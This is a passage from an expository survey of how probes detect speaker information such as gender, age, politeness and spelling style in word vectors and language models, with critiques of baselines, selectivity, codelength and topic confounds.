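Here x is the vector for a review, p is the estimated probability that its author is over 45, and σ is the squeezing function from skip-gram's formula. The probe learns w and b. Like a semantic axis, w is a direction in the space, but it comes from labelled examples instead of seed words. Other probes are small neural networks, which can also find patterns that no single direction captures.

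An averaged vector preserves a lot of information about the text. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence and trained probes on the result. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.997 at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained and 0.95 at estimating its length. They scored 0.50 at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, because an average of static vectors is the same in any word order. With BERT, whose vectors depend on word order, the score on this task was 0.94. The averaged static vector of a review is therefore much like a list of its words with a rough measure of its length, and a probe for the author's age can use either.

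### What a score has to beat

Men wrote 79 per cent of the posts in one large Reddit collection, so a program that always answers "man" would be right 79 per cent of the time. Many researchers therefore report F1 instead of accuracy. For the label "woman", it combines precision P, the share of the probe's "woman" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of women's posts that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

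Researchers can calculate F1 for one label or average it over all of them. With two labels, guessing each label at random as often as it occurs gives an average F1 of 50 out of 100. Klubička and Kelleher also trained their probes on randomly generated vectors, to measure how well a probe scores when it can learn only how common each label is.

A second comparison uses a language model with the same architecture but no training. Its random weights still give different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that probes are often not much more accurate on trained models than on untrained ones.

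The most useful comparison for speaker information is a classifier that sees only the text itself, as counts of words or short strings of letters. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of such a simple method the floor and proposes reporting how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Garg applied this comparison to the Othello network, first labelling each square "mine", "yours" or empty. The floor, a baseline that recorded who placed each disc but ignored later flips, was right on 81 per cent of squares. The linear probe was right on 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. With the original black and white labels, a linear probe was right on only 74 per cent, below its floor of 80 per cent.

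### Random labels and selectivity

A powerful probe might do well because it has learned the task itself, with the vectors serving only to identify the words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Their real task was to predict parts of speech, of which there were 45, from the vectors of ELMo, an early contextual model. In the control task "nurse" might count as a verb and "the" as a plural noun. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising the label of each word. They defined selectivity as

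selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent accurate on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the network could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, its similar accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence of how the vectors are organised. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on parts of speech.

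Selectivity can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random labels, although a different test had indicated that it learned little by itself. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that vectors contain nothing that helps predict random labels. That assumption is false because the vectors identify the word, and in this control task the word determines the label.

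Selectivity has a more serious limitation in research on speakers. Random labels help to detect memorisation, but they don't rule out a confound, a third factor that goes along with the label. Suppose the women in a collection write mostly about skincare and the men mostly about cars. A probe that detects only the topic will predict gender well and random labels badly, so its selectivity will be high even though it has found nothing about how women or men write. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the vectors "genuinely" encode the property in question.

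If researchers know what a confound is, they can design control labels to account for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for vectors taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a vector's position in the chain partly predicted its label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among vectors at the same position, so a probe can use position but nothing else. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases. Research on speakers could use the same design by shuffling the writers' genders among texts on the same topic. Any advantage on the real labels would then have to come from something other than differences between the topics as the researcher had divided them.

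### Counting bits

Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with minimum description length, which also takes into account how hard the probe had to work. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, she sends a first small block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

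L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | vectors in block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. A label that the probe predicts with near certainty costs almost nothing, one to which it gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs many. If the probe needs thousands of examples before it improves, the early blocks are expensive.

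Sending 10,000 balanced binary labels without the vectors takes 10,000 bits. If the vectors reduce the codelength to 8,000 bits, the compression is 10,000/8,000, or 1.25. The balance matters because, if men had written 75 per cent of the texts, somebody who knew only that proportion could send the labels in about 8,100 bits, a compression of 1.23 without any vectors.

With ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 93.7 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 96.3 per cent accurate on random labels, so it failed by selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies. But the real labels took about 173,000 bits to encode and the random ones 302,000, which shows that the probe could learn both but learned the real ones with much less effort. Codelengths, unlike accuracies, also stayed stable across ten probe designs. However, they do not protect against confounds, because a topic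 that predicts gender also shortens the code for the gender labels.

### The text as an upper limit

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised an objection to the whole enterprise. A language model computes its vectors from the text and nothing else, so the vectors can't contain more information about a label than the text does:

I(label; vectors) ≤ I(label; text)

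Here I is mutual information, which Yetman uses to measure decodable information. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the two sides are equal for BERT, because different sentences practically never receive identical vectors, and one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. On this view, BERT's vectors contain information about an author's gender if and only if the author's text does. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes, because when the aim is to estimate information, a weak probe underestimates it.

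But mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. A letter in an unbroken cipher contains as much information as the same letter in plain English, but a reader without the key can use only the plain English version. Researchers who train probes want to know how easily a simple classifier can extract something from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this question is meaningful and call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. Codelength is a good candidate because it increases with every example the probe needs.

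The reply justifies probing but changes what its results mean. "RoBERTa encodes gender" now means that gender is easier to predict from RoBERTa's vectors than from some baseline. The obvious baseline is the text itself, so the claim requires a comparison with word counts. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison for parts of speech in eleven languages, and BERT's vectors yielded more information than context-free word vectors in only five.

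### Gender and age in SocioProbe

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic search for speaker information of this kind. It used Trustpilot product reviews whose writers had stated their gender and age, and posts by men and women on Reddit, Facebook and the fitness site Fitocracy. One set of Facebook posts came from members of the US Congress and another from other public figures. For age, the study compared writers under 35 with writers over 45.

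They tested eight models from two families, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa. They averaged the last layer's vectors over each text, trained a small neural network on the averages and calculated codelengths. For comparison, they trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The results depended heavily on the source. With RoBERTa large, the F1 was 80.68 for the gender of public figures and 57.32 for the gender of members of Congress. Both probing methods gave similar results for the models. The latest large version of DeBERTa beat RoBERTa large by 6.93 points on grammar but was no better at predicting who had written a text, so a model evidently doesn't encode more about the speaker just because it is better at general language tasks.

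The size of the two gender results is hard to judge because the classes were unequal and Lauscher and colleagues write only that they report "the F1 measure". Women wrote 67 per cent of the public figures' posts and 25 per cent of those from Congress. If the measure was averaged over men and women, informed guessing would score 50, and the probe gained 31 points on public figures and 7 on Congress. If it was calculated for women alone, a program that always answered "woman" would score 80.0 on public figures and 39.8 on Congress. The probe's gain would then be under 1 point on public figures and about 18 on Congress. The first reading fits their own interpretation better, but a majority baseline beside each result would have shown which is correct. The ambiguity matters little for the Trustpilot reviews because their classes are almost equal.

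**Layers.** Lauscher and colleagues repeated the test on every layer of six models. Higher layers tended to give better predictions, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and in one DeBERTa model the lower layers often did better. Scores for grammar rose much more steeply from lower to higher layers. Lauscher and colleagues conclude that information about authors is spread through the network. Scores would also differ little between layers if much of the information lay in the choice of words, which is available from the first layer on, but they didn't test the input table.

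**Training data.** Lauscher and colleagues also compared RoBERTa-style models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the original RoBERTa base, trained on about 30 billion. The average F1 rose by 2.61, 1.98, 0.30 and then 8.56 points. The learning curves had not flattened at the largest size, and they infer that models need large amounts of text to acquire this information. However, the last gain is oddly large, given that the previous tenfold increase in text added only 0.30 points. The smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's training text also included news and web pages, which are closer in style to Facebook and Reddit posts. The jump may therefore be due to the kind of text as well as the amount.

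Further training on other tasks, such as answering questions or judging sentiment, didn't improve the predictions and sometimes made them worse, mainly in the last five to ten layers. This suggests that the information helps little with those tasks, since training on them partly overwrites it.

### Topic and other clues to the author

Lauscher and colleagues attribute the contrast between public figures and Congress to formality, saying that people reveal less of themselves in formal writing. Topic would also explain the contrast. Members of Congress all write about bills, votes and constituents, whether they are men or women, while a collection of other public figures may contain male athletes who write about matches and actresses who write about films. Their results can't separate the two explanations without a baseline built from word counts or a comparison within topics.

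Individual authors are another possible confound. A well-known person's posts repeat the same tour dates, slogans and hashtags. Lauscher and colleagues describe a standard split of the posts, with 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing, but don't mention keeping each author's posts together. If the same senator's posts are in both the training and test sets, the probe can predict gender by identifying the senator. Text length is a third possible confound, since it can be recovered from averaged vectors and groups may differ in how much they write.

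Lauscher and colleagues go too far in writing that their work "unequivocally establishes" knowledge of social groups in these models. It shows that one can predict gender and age from the vectors to some degree, which is decodability in the weakest sense. If more women than men write about skincare, the topic is legitimate evidence about the author, and a human reader would use it too, so it is not simply an error to remove. But it is evidence about the author's interests, and the same words would show the same interests if a man had written them.

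The step from texts to single words adds a further difficulty. With a linear probe, one can work out what each word contributes, because the score of an average is the average of the scores:

w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n

If "husband" scores 3 towards "woman" in the invented review "My husband loves this drill" and the other four words score 0, the average is 0.6, so the probe predicts from one word that the author is a woman. "Husband" indicates the author's gender through its dictionary meaning and the fact that most people with husbands are women. A probe can therefore succeed even if hardly any word in the vocabulary has a social meaning beyond its denotation.

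Even this breakdown isn't possible for SocioProbe. Its probe was a neural network, for which the equation doesn't hold, and its vectors were contextual, so the vector for "drill" may already contain information from "husband". Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about the vectors of single words.

### Reading the user of a chatbot

Since 2024 researchers have looked for the same kind of information in chat models, where the speaker is the person typing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They found no suitable collection of real chats with labelled users, so they had two language models write conversations in which a simulated user had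 a given attribute. At the end of each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and probed the hidden state at the last position. This is the vector from which the model would predict its next word, rather than an average over the text.

The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate. Chen and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose in later layers and took this as a sign that the probes weren't merely picking up the raw text. Garg tested that idea in 2026 by training a classifier on short strings of words and letters from the same conversations, without any language model:

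| Attribute | Probe | Wording alone | Wording alone, other model's conversations | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | not tested | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

A classifier using only the wording of the conversations did about as well as the probes. The language model that wrote the conversations had been instructed to make sure they reflected the attribute, so the attribute was evident in the text. For the third column of figures, Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat. The lower scores indicate that some of the clues were habits of the model writing the dialogue, unrelated to gender or age. Garg notes that Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users, but these conversations can't be used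 to establish that because the classifier's scores leave the probes almost no room to do better.

Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes identified age, gender and education correctly 78 per cent of the time on average, which surprised eight of the participants. Answering "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right in at least 82 per cent of cases, because all 19 had a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Only gender varied enough in this group to be a real test. Averaged over all turns and attributes, accuracy was higher for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

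*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separates the topic from the user's identity more cleanly. The researchers used templates to write 14,000 conversations for three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes only on opening lines, some of which stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") and some of which did not. The probes became perfectly accurate on these lines, which is unsurprising because the lines contained the answer. The researchers then applied the probes to conversations in which users never stated their identity but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men.

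The topics moved the inferred identity towards the stereotyped group, especially for gender and race. For some groups this happened even after the user had stated a different identity. In one example, a man who asked about clothing design was identified as a woman. The topic confound is therefore partly inside the model. The hidden states that follow "I am a woman" resemble those that follow a question about clothing design, so a probe trained to detect the first also responds to the second. That resemblance may well come from the associations that WEAT measures in static vectors. If so, some of the apparent information about the speaker is information about the topic, and the probe will misidentify people who don't fit the stereotype.

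### Real conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict users' attributes, including age, gender, education and ethnicity. They used two large collections of real chats in which the users had described themselves. One has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States.

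In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, except for Gemma's predictions of education in the smaller collection. But the scores were low, with the best F1, averaged over all groups, at around 40. When the researchers reduced each attribute to two groups of equal size, the best score was around 70, compared with 50 for guessing. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, which makes sense because a non-native speaker's grammar and spelling show up whatever the topic.

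The models, the attributes, the position of the probe and the data all differed, so the drop in accuracy from above 90 to around 70 per cent doesn't mean that newer models hold less information about their users. Position probably matters little, since Chen and colleagues also probed the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence, and their probes were still 91 to 96 per cent accurate on simulated users. The main change was in the data. The simulated users in effect announced their gender all the time, which real people seldom do when asking about something like a holiday.

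Larger models might do better, since Neplenbroek and colleagues probed only the two smallest models in their 2026 study. They also asked a much larger one, Kimi K2.6, to state the attributes of users in the first collection. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it beat always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). It named common groups such as men and native speakers too often. Other research they cite found that language models came close to human performance at inferring such attributes from social media posts, where people may reveal more about themselves than in a single chat.

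Topic again accounted for part of what looked like an effect of identity. For example, younger users asked about job searches more often, and the models recommended lower salaries after conversations about job searches. Across all settings, controlling for topic reduced the statistical influence of users' attributes on the models' advice by a median of 15 per cent.

The larger collection comes closest to holding the topic constant, because participants in three-quarters of its conversations received one of 560 opening prompts. In those conversations, their choice of topic could reveal little about them except in later messages, although some prompts, such as a request for cafes in Pondicherry, may have gone mainly to one country. Gemma's probes still beat both baselines on this collection in the later layers, with F1 scores of about 30 across all groups. This is fair evidence that a chat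 model's hidden states carry some information about the speaker beyond the chosen topic, and that a linear probe can read little of it from a single conversation.

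## Tests for honorifics, formality, spelling and implied meaning

Comparing expressions that refer to the same thing and differ only in who uses them, or when, can help separate the effects of speakers from those of topics. For example, Korean speakers use different verb endings with a friend than with a customer, and English writers can choose between "going" and "goin". If the vectors for many such pairs differ in the same way, the difference can't come from what the words refer to, though it might still come from the topics people discuss in each style.

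### Korean verb endings

Korean marks politeness in its grammar. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles, each with its own verb endings, and notes that two are becoming less common. Speakers choose a style based on their relationship with the listener. For "eat", a speaker might use "meok-seupnida" (deferential), "meok-eoyo" (polite), "meok-eo" (intimate) or "meok-neunda" (plain). Politeness and formality are separate in Korean. People use the "-eoyo" style in informal conversation, but linguists count it as honorific because it shows respect for the listener.

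Edmiston and Kim asked whether static vectors reflect such distinctions in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Grammatical Information within Word Embeddings* (2019). They described 107 Korean affixes by hand in a table of yes-or-no features, four of which were pragmatic: formal, not formal, honorific and familiar. They then compared the table with six models trained on Korean Wikipedia, including skip-gram, GloVe and fastText.

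Most of these models have vectors for whole words but not for affixes, so Edmiston and Kim used distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. The imitating network learned a representation of every affix by learning to reproduce each word's vector from its stem and affixes. The researchers tried three network designs, and the average cosine between the original vectors and the imitations ranged from 0.69 to 0.98.

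For each affix, Edmiston and Kim then took the other affixes with the most similar features in the table and checked how many were also among its nearest neighbours in the learned representations. On pragmatic features the overlap was 68 to 72 per cent, about the same as the random baseline's 69 to 71 per cent. On semantic features, such as past tense or plural, the best combination of model and network reached 33 per cent, compared with 2 or 3 per cent by chance. They concluded that the models seemed insensitive to pragmatic information, at least after distillation.

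The pragmatic test could hardly have detected a modest effect. An affix tied with 74 others on average, which implies that nearly 90 of the 107 affixes have the same pragmatic description, presumably because most affixes have nothing to do with politeness. If 89 share it, each of them has 88 equally good matches among the other 106 affixes, so it would score 83 per cent by chance and 80 per cent even with the worst possible vectors. The other affixes, about 18 of them, have distinctive descriptions but contribute only a sixth of the average. If they had beaten chance by 20 points, as affixes did with several models on semantic features, their gain would have raised the average by only 3 or 4 points.

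The training text made success even less likely. Edmiston and Kim point out that Wikipedia contains almost no honorifics, and they limited the vocabulary to 10,000 words. The model therefore had few examples from which to learn how people use honorific endings.

Two years later, *Identifying Linguistic Structures in Continuous Spaces* (Edmiston, 2021) reported a positive result with KoBERT, a BERT model trained on Korean. The text came from film subtitles as well as Wikipedia, so it included ordinary conversation. KoBERT often splits words into stems and affixes, so Edmiston could collect contextual vectors for the affixes directly, from up to 750 occurrences of each. The test used four pairs of endings, such as plain "-eo" and honorific "-eoyo".

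Edmiston looked by eye for the distinction between honorific and plain endings, using two methods. In a principal components analysis, the two kinds of ending overlapped on the first two components but separated on the sixth. They also occupied different regions of a self-organizing map, which uses all 768 numbers in each vector to place similar vectors close together on a flat grid.

The test uses only four pairs. A component that separated the two members of every pair would have a one in eight chance of putting all four honorific endings on the same side, and there were many components to choose from. Three of the four honorific endings are just the plain ending with "-yo" added, so the test mostly covers one marker. In the fourth pair, the plain ending "-ta" is the normal ending in Korean encyclopaedia articles, while the honorific "-seupnida" is used mainly in speech and public address,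 so part of that contrast may come from the difference between Wikipedia and subtitles.

The surrounding text could explain much of the rest. Edmiston suggests that KoBERT learned the distinction from other signs of politeness in the sentence, such as "japsusida", a very formal word for "eat", or a special marker for respected subjects. The contextual vector for "-eoyo" may contain these cues too. A better test would change only the ending. *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (2023) describes suitable sentences, designed to test which gender Japanese and Korean models assign to a speaker. Their verbs combine a noun with "do" ("suru" in Japanese, "hada" in Korean), so the noun stays the same while the ending changes with the level of politeness. If the vectors for several endings shifted in parallel, the shift would have to come from the endings.

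The two Korean studies differ in the type of vector, the training text, the number of affixes and the method, so they don't show that contextual models encode honorifics but static ones don't. The earlier study is weak evidence that static vectors lack this information, and the later one is moderate evidence that KoBERT has it.

### Widening the context to capture style

A static vector may also miss politeness because it is trained only on nearby words. Akama, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Style-sensitive Word Vectors*, assumed that speakers keep to one style throughout an utterance. Nearby words mainly reflect a word's grammar and meaning, but signs of its style could appear anywhere in the utterance, including well outside the usual training window.

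They tested this on about 30 million utterances by characters in Japanese stories from the web. They used CBOW, word2vec's other algorithm, which predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, and they varied which words counted as context. One version used five words on either side, another used the whole utterance, and a third used only words more than five places away. A fourth divided each vector into two halves and trained both on nearby words, but only the half meant for style on distant words.

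No benchmark for the style of words existed, so Akama and colleagues made one. They asked online workers to pick out words in an utterance that would change with the speaker's character, mood or situation. Fifteen workers then rated how similar in style the two words were in each of 1,000 random pairs, from −2 to +2. The researchers kept the 399 pairs for which more than ten workers agreed on whether the styles were similar or different. The table compares the vectors with these ratings and with separate ratings of similarity in meaning. The last column gives the share of a word's five nearest neighbours that are the same part of speech as the word.

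| Context used in training | Correlation with style ratings | Correlation with meaning ratings | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words on either side | 0.12 | 0.28 | 86% |
| Whole utterance | 0.37 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Only words more than five away | 0.56 | 0.16 | 59% |
| Divided vector, style half | 0.51 | 0.29 | 68% |
| Divided vector, other half | 0.10 | 0.18 | 88% |

With the same text and algorithm, changing the context raised the correlation with style from 0.12 to 0.56. The usual window therefore discards most of the information about style, and a researcher who trained only the ordinary version could easily have concluded that word vectors contain almost none.

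In the divided vectors, the style half grouped words by who would say them, and the other half grouped them by meaning. "Sessha" is an old-fashioned word for "I" that samurai and ninja use in Japanese fiction. Its nearest neighbours in the style half were forms of "gozaru", an equally old-fashioned verb meaning "be". In the other half, they were "boku", "ore" and "watashi", which also mean "I" but differ in formality and in who uses them.

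These scores probably overstate how well the method works in general. Fiction writers exaggerate their characters' speech, and the benchmark leaves out pairs on which people disagreed. Topic also persists through an utterance, as Akama and colleagues acknowledge, so the style half picks up some of it. It put "Santa" next to "reindeer", and in a version trained on English fan fiction it put "ninja" near "konoha", the name of a village in the manga *Naruto*. Topic can't account for the whole result, though, because the version that used only distant words scored highest on style but lowest on the meaning ratings, which included pairs related by topic.

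### Spelling variants

Spelling allows a stricter comparison than style, because "goin" and "going" are spellings of the same word. In *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, Nguyen and Grieve (2020) collected 794 pairs, each with an unusual and a conventional spelling of a word, covering seven types of variation. They trained skip-gram and fastText models on 14.1 million tweets from the London area and, separately, on 269 million Reddit comments.

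They first checked that different people use the different spellings. They sampled Twitter users for each form and estimated their ages with a program that uses the profile picture and name but not the tweets. By this estimate, 16 per cent of those who dropped a final "g" were 18 or under, compared with 7 per cent of those who wrote the full form. On Reddit, the dropped forms made up 3.8 per cent of such words in a forum for teenagers and 0.05 per cent in one for legal advice. Spelling therefore varies with both the writer and the situation, but this affects the vectors only if the neighbouring words differ enough too.

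One test used analogies. If dropping the "g" always shifts a vector in the same direction, then "cooking" minus "cookin" plus "movin" should be close to "moving". "Moving" may be the nearest neighbour of "movin" anyway, so Nguyen and Grieve also recorded how often choosing the nearest neighbour gave the right answer. The table shows the results for skip-gram, which can't compare letters because it treats each spelling as an unrelated symbol. The cosines are averages over Twitter and Reddit, and the percentages are for Reddit.

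| Type of variation | Example | Cosine with conventional spelling | Correct by nearest neighbour | Correct by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped "g" | goin | 0.48 | 10% | 38% |
| Lengthening | andddddd | 0.46 | 2% | 8% |
| Omitted vowels | grl | 0.48 | 8% | 24% |
| Neighbouring key | intetesting | 0.56 | 13% | 63% |
| Swapped letters | myslef | 0.66 | 52% | 66% |
| Common misspelling | existance | 0.71 | 57% | 88% |
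| British or American | flavour | 0.72 | 94% | 93% |

Spellings that are usually deliberate, such as a dropped "g", a lengthened word or missing vowels, lie furthest from the conventional forms. Common misspellings and swapped letters, which are mostly accidental, lie closer. In skip-gram, "goin" is typically less similar to "going" than "cars" is to "car" (the average cosine between a noun and its plural was 0.64), although only "cars" and "car" differ in what they refer to. The type of variation still had a significant effect when Nguyen and Grieve controlled for how common each form was. They suggest that writers reserve deliberate spellings for particular situations, which gives those spellings more distinctive contexts.

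The analogy results are harder to interpret as evidence of social meaning. Analogies improved most for words in which a letter was replaced by one from a neighbouring key, such as "intetesting", and people don't make these errors to sound casual. Typing errors may share a direction because they occur in hasty posts alongside other errors, or for some other reason unrelated to how people present themselves. A shared direction is evidence that a kind of spelling has characteristic contexts, but showing that those contexts are social requires other evidence.

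Nguyen and Grieve also trained a linear probe to predict the type of variation from the difference between a pair's two vectors. G-dropping mostly affects verbs, so a probe could do well just by recognising verbs. As a control, they trained another probe on the conventional word's vector and the frequency of the unusual form. For skip-gram vectors scaled to length 1, the F1 averaged over the seven types rose from 0.48 with the control to 0.74 on Reddit, but only from 0.53 to 0.57 on Twitter. On Twitter, analogies also did worse than the nearest neighbour for several types. The Reddit collection has 19 times as many posts, which may be why its vectors carry more detail about rare spellings. The same is expected in theory, because compression damages rare pairs most.

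These results are good evidence that static vectors trained on a large corpus capture more about a spelling than which word it stands for. They don't show what "goin" conveys about a person, and they depend on leaving variant spellings unchanged in the training text. In *A Part-of-Speech Tagger for Yiddish* (2022), the nearest neighbours of an unusual spelling were other spellings of the same word, which helps a program that only needs the meaning. Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, trained vectors specifically to bring misspellings close to the correct forms. Sociolinguists criticise this practice for removing social meaning.

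Finding variants by hand works for English, where most people agree on the standard forms, but written Luxembourgish is much less settled. Lutgen, Plum and Purschke (2026), in *A Subword Embedding Approach for Variation Detection in Luxembourgish User Comments*, trained fastText on about 1.42 million comments from a news site and used a program to group words with similar vectors and spellings. The program produced about 800 groups, which they sorted by hand. Some groups contained several spellings of one word, such as "Zäit", "Zeit" and "Zait" for "time".

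Other groups contained different words with the same unusual spelling. "Dat" and "wat", roughly "that" and "which", formed one group, while the nonstandard forms "dad" and "wad" formed another. "Déi", "wéi" and "méi" also appeared together, as did "dèi", "wèi" and "mèi". Lutgen and colleagues take this as a sign that the variants have social meaning and that the vectors represent it. If so, "dad" and "wad" lie close together for the same reason as "workin'" and "nothin'".

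fastText's use of letters makes this difficult to judge. Its strings here were three to seven characters long, counting the start and end of the word as characters. "Dèi" shares a string with "wèi" but none with "déi", so letters alone might explain why it joined the first. They can't explain "dad" in the same way. It shares one string with "wad" (its ending) and one with "dat" (its beginning), so its separation from "dat" probably reflects how people use it. Lutgen and colleagues caution that their method can't tell whether a pattern comes from a social group, the habits of individual authors or a change over time.

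They had outside evidence for some regional forms. A language survey had found that "muar", meaning "tomorrow", is mainly a southern form, and that a few speakers, mostly in the east, use "moar". The comments contained 604 instances of "muar" and 338 of "moar", and few authors used both. The program put both in the same group as the standard "muer", which showed that the three forms were related, but the information about regions came from the survey.

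### How people and language models judge a spelling

None of these studies compared vectors with what readers infer from a spelling. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) collected such judgements but compared them with language models' answers, not with vectors. They wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differed in one spelling, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". A group of 217 people from Britain judged how formal the tweets were, how careful the writers were and how old the writers might be, giving about 22 ratings per tweet for each question.

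Unconventional spellings lowered average formality from 66 to 22 on a scale of 100, carefulness from 75 to 33, and the estimated age from 33 to 22. This fits the Twitter data on who lengthens words and drops the "g".

The researchers put the same questions to 12 language models, the newest from 2025. When a prompt showed both versions of a tweet, GPT-5's average ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with people's. A trivial program that gave every conventional tweet about 100 and every unconventional one about 0 reached 0.72, so Nguyen and Rosseel also compared how much the rating dropped within each pair. A model does well on this measure only if its ratings reflect that some spellings matter more than others. GPT-5 scored 0.52 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.58, while the trivial program scored −0.06.

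They also replaced the unusual spellings with invented words, so that "doin" became something like "miing". GPT-5's correlation for the ratings remained high (0.80), but its correlation for the drops fell to −0.01. The models were therefore responding to the particular spelling and not just to an unfamiliar word. The table gives the average drops for four types of spelling.

| Type of variation | Formality, people | Formality, GPT-5 | Carefulness, people | Carefulness, GPT-5 |
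|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for letters | 56 | 49 | 34 | 62 |
| Dropped "g" | 47 | 42 | 41 | 53 |
| Swapped letters | 30 | 33 | 50 | 72 |
| Neighbouring key | 36 | 31 | 57 | 73 |

People regard "2morrow" as very informal but only moderately careless, and a typing error as careless but less informal. GPT-5's formality ratings show the same contrast. Its carefulness ratings follow roughly the same order as people's, but it rates deliberate spellings such as "2morrow" as much more careless than people do.

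When the prompt contained only one tweet at a time, the models' correlations with the human drops fell below 0.2. People had always seen both versions, with the relevant word underlined, so the comparison is fairer when the prompt also includes both. But ordinary users don't supply a conventionally spelled version of each message, and it is still unclear how finely models distinguish spellings when nobody points them out.

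The models had to use the spelling to produce these answers, and distances between vectors can't show that kind of use. But the study doesn't establish whether the information is in the input vector for a form like "nvr" or whether the model works it out in later layers from fragments of the word and the rest of the prompt.

### Implied meaning in whole sentences

Much of what people communicate isn't attached to any one word. "Bart managed to pass the test" suggests, without stating it, that passing was unexpected. Linguists call this an implicature. Someone who says "Sam quit smoking" or "Sam didn't quit smoking" assumes that Sam used to smoke. This is a presupposition, a background assumption that still holds when the sentence is negated or turned into a question.

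In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether text embeddings capture meanings of this kind. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole sentence or passage, and search engines use these vectors to find related texts. They compared 14 models on seven sets of tests. Their baseline was a bag of tokens, which counts how often each word or word fragment occurs and ignores the order. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GTE-Qwen had the highest average, but other models did better on individual sets, so the last column combines the results of three models.

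| Test | Random guessing | Bag of tokens | GTE-Qwen | Best model on this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | 48.5 | 56.5 | 73.4 | 80.3 |
| Presupposition | 54.1 | 75.3 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Reference | 38.8 | 48.2 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| Stance on politicians | 51.3 | 73.4 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| Implicit hate speech | 27.5 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 67.1 |
| Social bias | 59.2 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| Political bias in news | 34.5 | 41.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 |
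| Average | 44.8 | 62.2 | 75.2 | |

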